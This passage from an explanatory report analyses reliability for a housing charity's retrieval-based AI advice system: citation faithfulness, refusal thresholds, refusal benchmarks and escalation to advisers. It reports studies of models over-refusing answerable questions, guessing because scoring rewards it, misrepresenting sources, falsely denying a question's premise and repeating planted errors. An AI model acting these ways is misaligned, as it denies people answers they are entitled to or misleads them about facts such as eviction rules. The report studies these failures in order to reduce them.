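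Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but it gives no reason to assume that a model that answers better will also cite more faithfully.

Even when a tenant gets a true claim with a good source, the charity should care how the model arrived at it, because an answer that comes from training will not change when the charity updates its documents. The charity can test for this by changing a rule in a private copy of the collection, for example from four months' notice to five, and asking the question again. If the answer is still four months with the same citation, the document probably did not determine it.

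### What a closed collection fixes

A supported claim can still be false, as the 2024 leaflet on section 21 shows, because the test covers only whether the claim follows from the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude source quality from their test and expect other checks to cover it.

The charity can do much of that work in advance by restricting the system to a closed collection, a set of documents that its staff have chosen and keep up to date. This largely removes the problem of unsuitable publishers. Dead links are also rare because staff can test every address each night, and checking is easier because the charity has a copy of every page.

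A closed collection goes out of date unless someone maintains it. Suppose rule changes make 50 of its 500 documents wrong each year, spread evenly through the year. If staff review everything once a year, each of those documents stays wrong for six months on average, so about 25 are wrong at any time. With monthly reviews, about two are. For changes announced in advance, such as those of 1 May 2026, staff can prepare the new text and replace the old document on the day the change takes effect.

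Every document therefore needs an owner, a review date and, where possible, an expiry date after which the system stops retrieving it. PayPal's outdated article shows that approving a whole website is not enough, because the article was wrong even though it came from the most authoritative publisher for that question.

A model can misrepresent good sources. In CiteTrace, GPT-5 drew 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, the highest share of the ten models, but still distorted its sources more often than most. A system may also use an accurate page that applies to someone else, such as by giving a lodger a rule for private tenants. If the collection has no relevant page, the model lacks evidence and should refuse to answer.

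### How often people open the sources

Readers may seldom check citations, though operators sometimes defend unreviewed answers by pointing out that readers can follow the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in the replies. They checked a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and 42% of participants checked at least once. "Checking" only meant hovering over the citation to see the web address, so fewer probably read a page.

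Other measured click rates are also low. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, found that people clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports that the highest click rate for any of nine chatbots was about 12%, even though the researchers had asked participants to judge the answers' accuracy. That study had only 12 participants, all students.

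People report more checking than these studies observed. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK Ipsos survey said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study for a publishers' association, which has an interest in the result.

People with professional training do not always check sources either. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 13 of 75 said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

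Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations don't support it. Ding and colleagues found that links chosen at random raised trust compared with no links, though less than relevant links did. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a representative US sample, likewise found that links and citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already doubted the answers.

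If the charity's readers checked a source for 9.8% of answers, they would do so for about 31 of its 320 wrong answers a month. Even if they spotted the mistake every time, 289 wrong answers would get through, compared with 80 when advisers read every draft. Readers may check suspicious answers more often, which would reduce that number, but the section 21 leaflet would confirm the wrong answer to anyone who opened it.

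The charity should still show its sources. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Advisers also need the links when they investigate a complaint. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, participants hovered over references more often than they clicked them, so a preview showing the exact supporting sentence may reach more readers than a link alone. But the charity should not lower its estimate of harmful errors on the assumption that readers will check the sources.

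An automatic check can cover every claim before the answer goes out. Suppose 5% of claims lack support and the checker removes 60% of those. About 2% of the remaining claims would be unsupported, and the share of six-claim answers with at least one unsupported claim would fall from 26% to about 11%. The checker will also remove some supported claims, and if it removes an answer's main claim, the system may have to refuse to answer.

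## Refusing when the evidence is thin

A system that cannot support an answer's main claim should refuse, and it can often do so before writing anything. Suppose a lodger asks the housing charity whether her landlady has to protect her deposit, and the search returns three passages about private tenants' deposits. The passages are on the right subject but do not answer the question. The model might have learned the answer in training, but it might report 95% confidence whether or not it did.

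Developers have to find out whether the passages contain an answer, whether the model could answer correctly without them, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

### Whether the passages contain an answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved passages sufficient if someone could draw a plausible, definite answer to the question from them. Passages on the right subject can still be insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient.

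This test needs no reference answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. When Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult examples, it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 700 of the charity's 10,000 questions a month.

The definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be wrong, so a sufficiency check would not catch the old section 21 leaflet.

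Joren and colleagues also found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. A system that refused all such questions would lose many correct answers. The charity should accept that loss, because it requires a source for every claim and because a model trained before May 2026 may have learned the old eviction rules. Answering is easier to justify in a general-purpose assistant whose users are not promised sources.

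An organisation can also combine the sufficiency label with the main model's confidence. Joren and colleagues fed both into a small separate model and used its output to determine when to refuse. This raised the correct share of delivered answers by 2% to 10%.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, or by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Either way, they have to check the figure against graded answers.

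Suppose the charity's system drafts an answer to all 10,000 questions a month, including the 2,000 it now passes to advisers. Grading a sample of the drafts suggests the following results.

| Stated confidence | Drafts a month | Wrong drafts | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 95% | 2,000 | 120 | 94% |
| 92% | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 350 | 65% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |

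The system is well calibrated when it is very confident, but overconfident otherwise. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of drafts. It is only 4.4 percentage points here because half the drafts are in the top row. The gap in the bottom row is 20 points.

Calibration is also not enough. Of the 10,000 drafts, 87.3% are right. A system that reported 87.3% confidence for every draft would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the charity decide which drafts to withhold. A useful confidence score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

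### When an answer is worth the risk

A scoring rule can turn confidence into a decision. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when the confidence p is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 9 points at 0.9, and 99 points at 0.99. The trustees can therefore choose t by deciding how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one, and set it higher for topics where errors are serious.

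The rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate. With t at 0.9, the system would answer the 1,000 questions in the 92% row. It would earn 850 points for the right answers and lose 1,350 for the wrong ones, which is 500 points worse than refusing all the questions.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or a refusal. This is the same rule with t set to 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still guess. They note that a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty and never invents anything.

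Kalai and colleagues trace a model's wrong guesses to an earlier stage of training, when it learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model at this stage to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers who want high test scores have little reason to encourage that. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

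They propose changing how the most widely used tests are scored, since a few extra tests for false statements would not outweigh all the others. The argument explains the incentive to guess well, but does not measure how much less models would guess if the scoring changed. In the meantime, the charity should not choose a model by its accuracy on a public leaderboard, and its own tests should penalise a wrong answer more than a refusal.

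### What fewer errors cost

The charity can reduce errors by refusing more questions. The next table uses the same 10,000 drafts to show what happens as the charity lowers the confidence required for an answer.

| Lowest confidence answered | Answer rate | Wrong answers a month | Error rate among answered questions | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | 3,780 |
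| 95% | 70% | 170 | 2.4% | 1,900 |
| 92% | 80% | 320 | 4.0% | 1,050 |
| 80% | 90% | 670 | 7.4% | 400 |
| 60% | 100% | 1,270 | 12.7% | 0 |

The charity's present system is in the third row. Moving to the fourth would add 1,000 answers and raise the average error rate from 4.0% to 7.4%. Of the added answers, 350, or 35%, would be wrong. The trustees should consider that rate as well as the average, because the average alone may make the change seem acceptable.

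None of the rows reaches the 0.5% error rate that the charity needs to keep serious errors within its limit. Even a system that refused half of all questions would have twice that error rate. The charity has to improve the answers themselves, which better evidence can do without many more refusals.

In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a research assistant that searches a collection of scientific papers and reads them before answering. Without search, the model Qwen3.8-27B answered 96% of 199 questions and got about 60% of those answers wrong. In the full system, which could also search the web, it answered 92.5% and got 5.4% wrong.

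### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

If the charity picks whichever threshold looks best on a set of graded questions, it will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. Conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for setting thresholds, account for this.

One version starts with n graded questions drawn at random from real use. For each possible threshold, developers count the questions that would receive a wrong answer, with refusals counting as harmless. They then choose the lowest threshold for which

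(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the limit

Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so it never increases the number of wrong answers. The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then no higher than the limit. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores will lead to more refusals.

With 1,000 graded questions and a limit of 2%, the charity can accept at most 19 wrong answers. On the figures above, it would expect about 17 at a 95% threshold and 32 at a 92% threshold. It would therefore choose the 95% threshold and answer 70% of questions.

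That limit applies to all questions, including refused ones. To control the error rate among answered questions, the charity can use confidence bounds instead. It tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first whose bound exceeds the required level. Suppose that level is 4% and the 1,000 questions give exactly the expected results.

- At 99%, 5 of 500 answers are wrong, and the upper bound is 2.1%.
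- At 95%, 17 of 700 are wrong, and the bound is 3.6%.
- At 92%, 32 of 800 are wrong, and the bound is 5.3%.

The charity again has to choose 95%. The observed error rate at 92% is exactly 4%, but the test is too small to show that the true rate is no higher.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence bound because it holds on average across possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that lets through too many errors. Even so, the guarantee requires a lot of data when the error limit is low. For a limit of two serious errors in 10,000 questions (0.02%), the formula requires at least 4,999 graded questions, even if none of them receives a seriously wrong answer.

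Both methods fail if future questions or answers differ from the graded ones. A threshold set in April 2026 would have treated confident answers about section 21 as safe, and many of those answers became wrong on 1 May. A new model, new instructions or a different set of documents can also change the confidence scores, so the charity has to set the threshold again after each change. If an LLM judge graded the answers, the guarantee doesn't account for any errors the judge missed.

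The guarantee also limits only the average error rate across all questions, so the rate for eviction questions can be much higher. The charity needs separate thresholds for its riskiest topics, with enough graded questions for each. It also has to report the answer rate, because a system that refuses every question meets any error limit.

### How to test refusal

The charity needs to test the system on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a system that never refuses can score well on the first kind alone, and one that always refuses can score well on the second. To get unanswerable questions, the charity can collect real ones that its documents do not answer, or take answerable ones and remove the documents that answer them.

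Fischer and colleagues asked 50 questions that each depended on a single scientific paper, then removed the papers from a copy of the collection and asked again. They also switched off web access so that the system could not find the papers elsewhere. In the table, a model passes a pair if it answered correctly with the paper present and refused without it.

| Model | Refused with the paper present | Refused with the paper removed | Pairs passed |
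|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30% | 86% | 28 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 24 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 16 of 50 |

Fischer and colleagues emphasise that, when the collection lacked the relevant paper, the models refused 80% to 89% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. That is a good result, but the same models also refused about a third of the questions when the paper was in the collection. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, for example if the search missed the paper, but to the person asking they are still over-refusals because the collection contained the answer.

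Counting pairs shows both failures. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

Removing a document can leave its content available elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues had to fix their method after noticing that a second index still contained the text of the removed papers. If the charity deletes its page on lodgers but keeps a list of common questions that repeats the rule, the system will be right to answer.

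The model may also have learned the missing fact in training. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with questions about invented companies, products and people. It includes 54 questions made unanswerable by removing the relevant documents. It has only three questions with passages that contradict each other and three with passages cut off partway through, so a perfect score on either kind rules out only failure rates above 63%.

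The share of refusals that are correct depends on how many of the test questions are unanswerable. Suppose the charity's system refuses 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of its refusals would be correct. But if only 1,000 of the 10,000 real questions are unanswerable, it will refuse 900 of those and 900 answerable ones, so half of its refusals will be mistakes. The charity should therefore report the two refusal rates separately, then use the real mix of questions to estimate how many people it will turn away unnecessarily.

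A refusal is more useful when it says what information is missing. "I don't know" gives a tenant nothing to act on, while "The answer depends on whether you live with your landlord" tells them what to add. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measure whether refusals do this correctly. When training their model, they gave 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for identifying the reason, and deducted a point for refusing an answerable one.

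### What 27 models did when the answer was missing

The largest recent test of refusal in RAG systems, *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), uses a collection built from the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. It includes 700 questions that the collection could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented later. It tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. The models could use both the retrieved passages and what they had learned in training.

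| Average across 40 configurations | No retrieval | One round of retrieval | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals of unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval significantly improved refusal in 38 of the 40 configurations. Allowing the model to ask for two more rounds made refusal significantly worse in 30 of them, and accuracy barely changed. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes, and answered from that. The extra rounds also gave the models more text to read, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of searching again from the effect of longer prompts.

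Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct refusal. Qwen3-Next 80B was 72.0% accurate but refused only 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, was 69.5% accurate and refused 83.3% of them, while still attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. An organisation cannot assume that a newer or more accurate model will be better at refusing, so it has to test refusal again whenever it changes models.

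Thakur and colleagues distinguish between admitting ignorance and denying the question's premise. One question was about how much protection is given by copper horse armor, which does not appear in the collection. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and so it would give no protection. Only the first reply counts as a correct refusal, because the second model had no grounds for saying the item did not exist.

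The same mistake could lead a tenant to lose her home. If the charity's collection dated from 2025 and she asked whether the ban on "no fault" evictions covered her flat, a system that denied the premise would tell her there was no ban. A test that checks only whether a direct answer is missing might count that reply as a refusal.

Premise denials made up 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions after one round of retrieval. Counting them as refusals changed the researchers' finding about release date but not their findings about retrieval. The researchers also did not tell the models that the game might contain newer items. The charity could try giving the model today's date and a warning that the rules may have changed.

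*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), found that search raised average accuracy on answerable questions across nine models from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. This seems to conflict with the benefit of retrieval on DeclineCraft, but the type of question probably explains much of the difference. The DeclineCraft questions have answers that are missing from the collection, which a first search can reveal. Xie and colleagues used questions that no search could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or what the capital of "Georgia" is when the question doesn't specify the country or the US state. For such questions, more pages mainly give the model more material for a wrong answer.

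AbstentionBench (2025) also focuses on unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 from about 20 datasets. Fischer and colleagues say the most important finding for their work was that training models to reason more made them about 24% worse at refusing. DeclineCraft's results are more mixed. Switching on extended reasoning significantly reduced correct refusals for eight of 13 models without retrieval, but its effect with retrieval varied by model.

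Developers can also train a model to refuse. One such model in DeclineCraft, Trust-Align 3B, refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The training made the model more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Three refusal rates from a banking test

A refusal rate means little unless we know how many of the questions were unanswerable. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the banking software vendor Backbase trained partly on questions whose passages do not contain the answer. On 258 banking questions, the model refused 12.0%, compared with 4.3% for Gemma 3 12B, the model it was based on, and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. The paper calls Gemma's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's over-refusal, and presents its own model as the balance between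 them.

The three rates alone do not support that conclusion, because the paper does not report how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable. However, a version of the model trained on all the data at once refused 46.5% of the questions (about 120), and 39% of those refusals (about 47) were correct. The test must therefore contain at least about 47 unanswerable questions, or 18% of the total.

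FinRAG-12B refused only 31 questions, so it must have answered at least 16 of the 47 unanswerable questions it should have refused. GPT-4.1 refused 52. It would have been the best of the three if it refused all 47 and only five answerable questions, but the published figures do not show whether it did. The figures also include only explicit refusals, so a hedged reply may have counted as an answer.

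A version of FinRAG trained in stages, as the final model was, refused 13.2% of the questions, and only 56% of those refusals were correct. It would therefore have turned away about 15 customers with answerable questions, and it answered at least 28 questions without enough evidence. A model can make both kinds of mistake even when its refusal rate looks moderate.

The paper's main accuracy score covers only answerable questions, and Gemma 3 12B, which hardly ever refused, scored highest. Although the test was partly meant to measure refusal, this score creates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, to answer rather than refuse.

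### When the passages are misleading

Refusal is harder when a passage seems to answer the question but is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on the same questions with a good passage, no passage and a misleading passage. Each misleading passage was a real one in which a plausible wrong answer, such as a different singer's name, replaced the right answer.

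When explicitly instructed to refuse if the passages were insufficient, the models answered no more than 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When it was misleading, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models followed the instruction reasonably well, since the misleading passages did contain enough information for an answer. The instruction also reduced the share of questions answered from good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%, although just over half of the lost answers had been wrong.

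Setiawan then had the models answer each question a second time without any passages, and refuse if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of answers based on misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models refused about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. With a less strict check, which looked for passages that contradicted the model's own answer, they refused 31% of those questions.

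Neither check would suit the charity. If a model learned the old eviction rules in training, what it learned would match the section 21 leaflet and contradict the correct new guidance, so the system might accept the wrong answer and refuse the right one. Larger models may do better than the three Setiawan tested, but removing the leaflet is more reliable.

RefusalBench (2026) covers more kinds of flawed evidence. According to Fischer and colleagues, the benchmark rewrites passages to make them ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete, speculative, wrongly scaled or based on a false premise, each at three levels of severity. Setiawan cites its finding that models correctly decided whether to refuse less than half the time on questions with several documents.

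When Thakur and colleagues gave models RefusalBench's instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages, the models declined many of the answerable DeclineCraft questions. Some of these refusals are unavoidable under such an instruction, because the search did not return the intended passage for 9% of the answerable questions. Better retrieval would reduce over-refusal as well as wrong answers.

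### Questions that are only partly answerable

People often ask several things at once. A tenant might write, "Is this notice valid, when would I have to leave, and can I claim my moving costs?" If the passages cover only the notice and the date, the system should answer those two parts and say that it has no information on moving costs. Refusing the whole question would withhold two useful answers, and answering all of it would require the system to make up the third.

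Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with three-part questions on subjects such as immigration and university admissions. The pilot used 30 cases and two models, and each part was scored separately. When the prompt simply supplied the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%.

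Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered, while Claude withheld none. The instruction is easy to add and clearly worth using, but the material in this test was short and always contained the passages for the covered parts, and a live search is less reliable at finding them.

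The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. In one case, the source material gave 6.5 as the required English score for most programmes, but the model left out "most programmes" and answered that the required score was 6.5. The equivalent error for the charity would be dropping "usually" from the four-month rule.

Automatic graders handle these cases poorly. In one comparison, RAGAS, a widely used tool that checks whether the source supports each statement, marked down all 20 answers, including five that Mohammadi had judged faultless. It treated sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. The charity's own source check should exempt such sentences, or it will penalise answers for acknowledging missing information.

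The results also depended on the choice of judge. After the instruction, 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or exaggerated claim, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. When Mohammadi gave the same answers to a stronger judge, the figures were 17% and 19%. He also found these cases difficult to label by hand.

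## Passing questions to a person

A tenant whose question the system refuses still needs an answer. The charity's system passes 2,000 questions a month to advisers, but this helps tenants only if those are the right questions and someone resolves them.

### When to pass a question on

Five events should trigger an escalation, and each needs its own measure.

| Trigger | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
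| Refusal | The documents do not cover the question | Share of refusals that come with the offer of a person |
| High-stakes topic | The tenant has a possession hearing on Thursday | Share of test questions on listed topics that the system passes on |
| Distress | "I can't do this any more" | Share of distressed test messages that the system passes on |
| Repeated question | The tenant asks the same thing a third way | Share of such conversations in which the system offers a person |
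| Explicit request | "Can I talk to someone?" | Share of requests that work the first time |

Explicit requests for a person are the easiest to handle, and the charity can reasonably require the system to pass on 100% of them. If the system asks the tenant to rephrase the question instead, that counts as a failure.

Distress is much harder to detect. A tenant who writes "doesn't matter, I won't be here next week" may be moving out or thinking of suicide, and the message contains neither a question nor an obvious keyword. Advisers can use old case files to write test messages like this. An unnecessary call from an adviser does little harm, so the system should pass doubtful cases to a person.

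The checks for distress and high-stakes topics have to run even when the system can answer the question. Otherwise someone who has to be in court the next morning could get an accurate answer about notice periods without being passed to a person.

A missed escalation is a question that should have gone to a person but did not. To find missed escalations, advisers have to read a random sample of the conversations that the system handled alone. Suppose they read 400 and decide that six needed a person. At that rate, 1.5%, the system would miss about 120 of the 8,000 questions answered each month.

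The 1.5% makes the problem look small because most of those 8,000 questions never needed an adviser. If 1,600 of the 2,000 questions passed on did need one, the system missed 120 out of 1,720, or 7%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of missed questions could be anywhere from about 45 to 260 a month. The 400 unnecessary escalations, at 12 minutes each, also take up 80 hours of advisers' time.

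### What a working handover includes

| Requirement | Typical failure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The tenant has to explain everything again | Share of cases in which the adviser asks for something the tenant has already said |
| Knowledge and authority | The adviser cannot settle the matter and transfers the tenant again | Share of cases that the first person resolves correctly |
| A time limit | The tenant gives up waiting | Share of all tenants passed on who reach an adviser in time |
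| A plan for closed hours | A message sent on Friday night waits until after Monday's hearing | Share of out-of-hours cases that get a reply by the promised time |

The adviser should receive the whole conversation, with any automatic summary above it. An adviser who saw only a summary that left out "I live with my landlady" would apply the wrong rules, and the tenant would have no reason to repeat that detail.

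Waiting times are easy to misreport. If 100 tenants call a charity, 80 reach an adviser within 15 minutes and the other 20 hang up, the charity could truthfully say it answered every completed call on time. The correct figure is 80%, because the people who hung up also needed help.

Outside opening hours, the system should tell users that nobody is available, offer a specific time for a callback, and give an emergency number for anyone who cannot wait. Staff can test this by sending messages at night and at weekends. They should also try the numbers, since a chatbot can keep giving out the number of a phone line that closed months ago.

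### The reliability of the whole service

The trustees also want to know how many of the people who ask a question end up with the right answer, whether it comes from the system or from an adviser. Let c be the answer rate, a the accuracy of the delivered answers, and h the share of passed-on questions that the human route resolves correctly. The system handles a share c of the questions and people handle the rest, so the reliability of the service is

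R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The charity's system answers 80% of questions with 96% accuracy. If its advisers resolve 90% of the rest, R is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.948. Out of 10,000 people, 7,680 get a right answer from the system and 1,800 from an adviser.

If the trustees require 95%, the service falls short by 20 people a month. To meet the target without changing the system, h must reach (0.95 − 0.768) ÷ 0.2, or 0.91. The charity could instead raise the accuracy of the system's answers from 96% to 96.25%, which has the same effect because the system answers four times as many questions as it passes on.

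The result depends on how the charity calculates h. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 tenants give up before reaching an adviser, and advisers resolve 1,800 of the remaining 1,900 cases. The correct divisor is 2,000, which gives 90%. Dividing by 1,900 gives 94.7%, and R would then be 95.7% and appear to meet the target. A second adviser should also check a sample of the answers, because a closed case is not necessarily resolved.

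Passing on more questions can raise R, but only up to a point. The next table uses the earlier results for different confidence thresholds and assumes that advisers always resolve 90% of cases and spend 12 minutes on each.

| Answer rate | Right answers from the system | Cases resolved by advisers | R | Adviser hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,730 | 0 | 87.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,330 | 900 | 92.3% | 200 |
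| 80% | 7,680 | 1,800 | 94.8% | 400 |
| 70% | 6,830 | 2,700 | 95.3% | 600 |
| 50% | 4,950 | 4,500 | 94.5% | 1,000 |

Lowering the answer rate from 80% to 70% meets the target, because the system gets only 85% of the additional questions passed to advisers right, while the advisers get 90%. Lowering it further to 50% adds mistakes and 400 hours of work, because the system gets 94% of those next 2,000 questions right, more than the advisers would.

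The gain at 70% is also easily lost. If h fell from 90% to 88% because the extra work tired the advisers or lengthened the queue, R would be 94.7%, slightly lower than before.

R also gives every failure the same weight, whether it concerns opening hours or an eviction, and counts an accurate reply to a suicidal tenant as a success. The trustees therefore still need their separate limit on serious errors, as well as a figure for missed escalations.

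### How many advisers the charity needs

At 12 minutes each, 2,000 escalated cases take 400 hours a month, as long as reviewing all the system's drafts would. Dropping the review saves the time spent reading drafts but doesn't reduce the time spent on escalated cases.

The number of advisers the charity needs depends on how unevenly cases arrive as well as on the total hours of work. If the advice line is open for 168 hours a month, about 12 cases arrive each hour and create 2.4 hours of work, which is more than two advisers can handle. According to Erlang C, a standard formula for queues, three advisers would be busy 79% of the time and 29% of tenants would wait more than 15 minutes. With four advisers, 4% would wait that long. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random during opening hours and that nobody hangs up.

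A chatbot can also lengthen the average case that reaches advisers, because it takes the simple questions. If the average case took 15 minutes instead of 12, three advisers would be busy 99% of the time and waits could stretch to hours. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models queues for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, notes that AI tools could change service times or let some people serve themselves. The charity should time real escalated cases before it sets its staffing.

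Giving advisers AI-written drafts may not save much of that time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials rarely used drafted replies, edited nearly all the ones they used, and did not consistently save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

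### Similar accuracy, different amounts of human work

Two equally accurate systems can need very different numbers of staff, because one system's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better than the other's.

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI measured this for their READY framework with 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an AI agent read a patient's record, gave a verdict, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. For each of 16 systems, the researchers chose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the verdict. They then tested on held-out cases whether the system and clinician together met a reliability target, using the same formula for R.

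On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, even though Sonnet 5's estimated reliability at that point was higher (85.6% against 82.8%). Both estimates are well above 76% because the researchers required a safety margin and a lower confidence bound above the target.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, but no clinician reviewed them. They then calculated how far the 90% figure could fall before each system missed the target. It could fall to 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, but only to 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also warn that the cases a system passes on may be harder than average, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases could be too high.

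The 76% target is low, since it allows almost one failure in four. At a target of 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. No system could have met a target above 90%, because the reviewers and the verdicts accepted without review were both at most 90% reliable. The charity can aim for 95% only because its system already gets 96% of its delivered answers right.

An organisation choosing between systems should compare them at several targets, because a comparison at one target can mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts better. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

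### What supervisors' approvals show

An organisation that already has people checking drafts may see their approvals as evidence that it can stop checking. Advisers at Citizens Advice in England, for example, use an assistant called Caddy to draft replies from trusted sources such as GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, and a supervisor approves, edits or rejects the drafts.

DSIT's *Caddy*, the UK technology department's page on the project, reports that 80% of responses in a randomised trial were good enough to go to advisers without revision. A checked response took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from over 1,000 calls, and that advisers with Caddy were one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The advisers judged this themselves, so it may not reflect whether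 the problem was resolved.

The 80% approval rate depends on the supervisors as well as on Caddy, because a supervisor may approve a wrong draft or edit a correct one to make it clearer. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* treats the rate as the share of correct answers.

If supervisors approve 95% of good drafts and 80% of all drafts, the number of wrong answers that get through depends on how many bad drafts they miss. The calculation is the same as for an LLM judge.

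| Share of bad drafts that supervisors approve | Share of all drafts that are bad | Share of approved drafts that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 30% | 23% | 9% |
| 65% | 50% | 41% |

An approval rate of 80% is compatible with all three rows, so it cannot show that the approved drafts are safe. It also cannot show what would happen without supervisors, because the drafts they now correct or reject would be sent too.

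Rejected drafts can show why a system's answers fail and which topics still need review. Citizens Advice traced problems with Caddy's answers to vague questions and to its use of only two websites, which did not cover some specialised cases about benefits and debt. An organisation can also compare rejection rates by topic. If supervisors reject 30% of drafts about eviction and 2% of those about opening hours, they should keep reviewing the eviction drafts.

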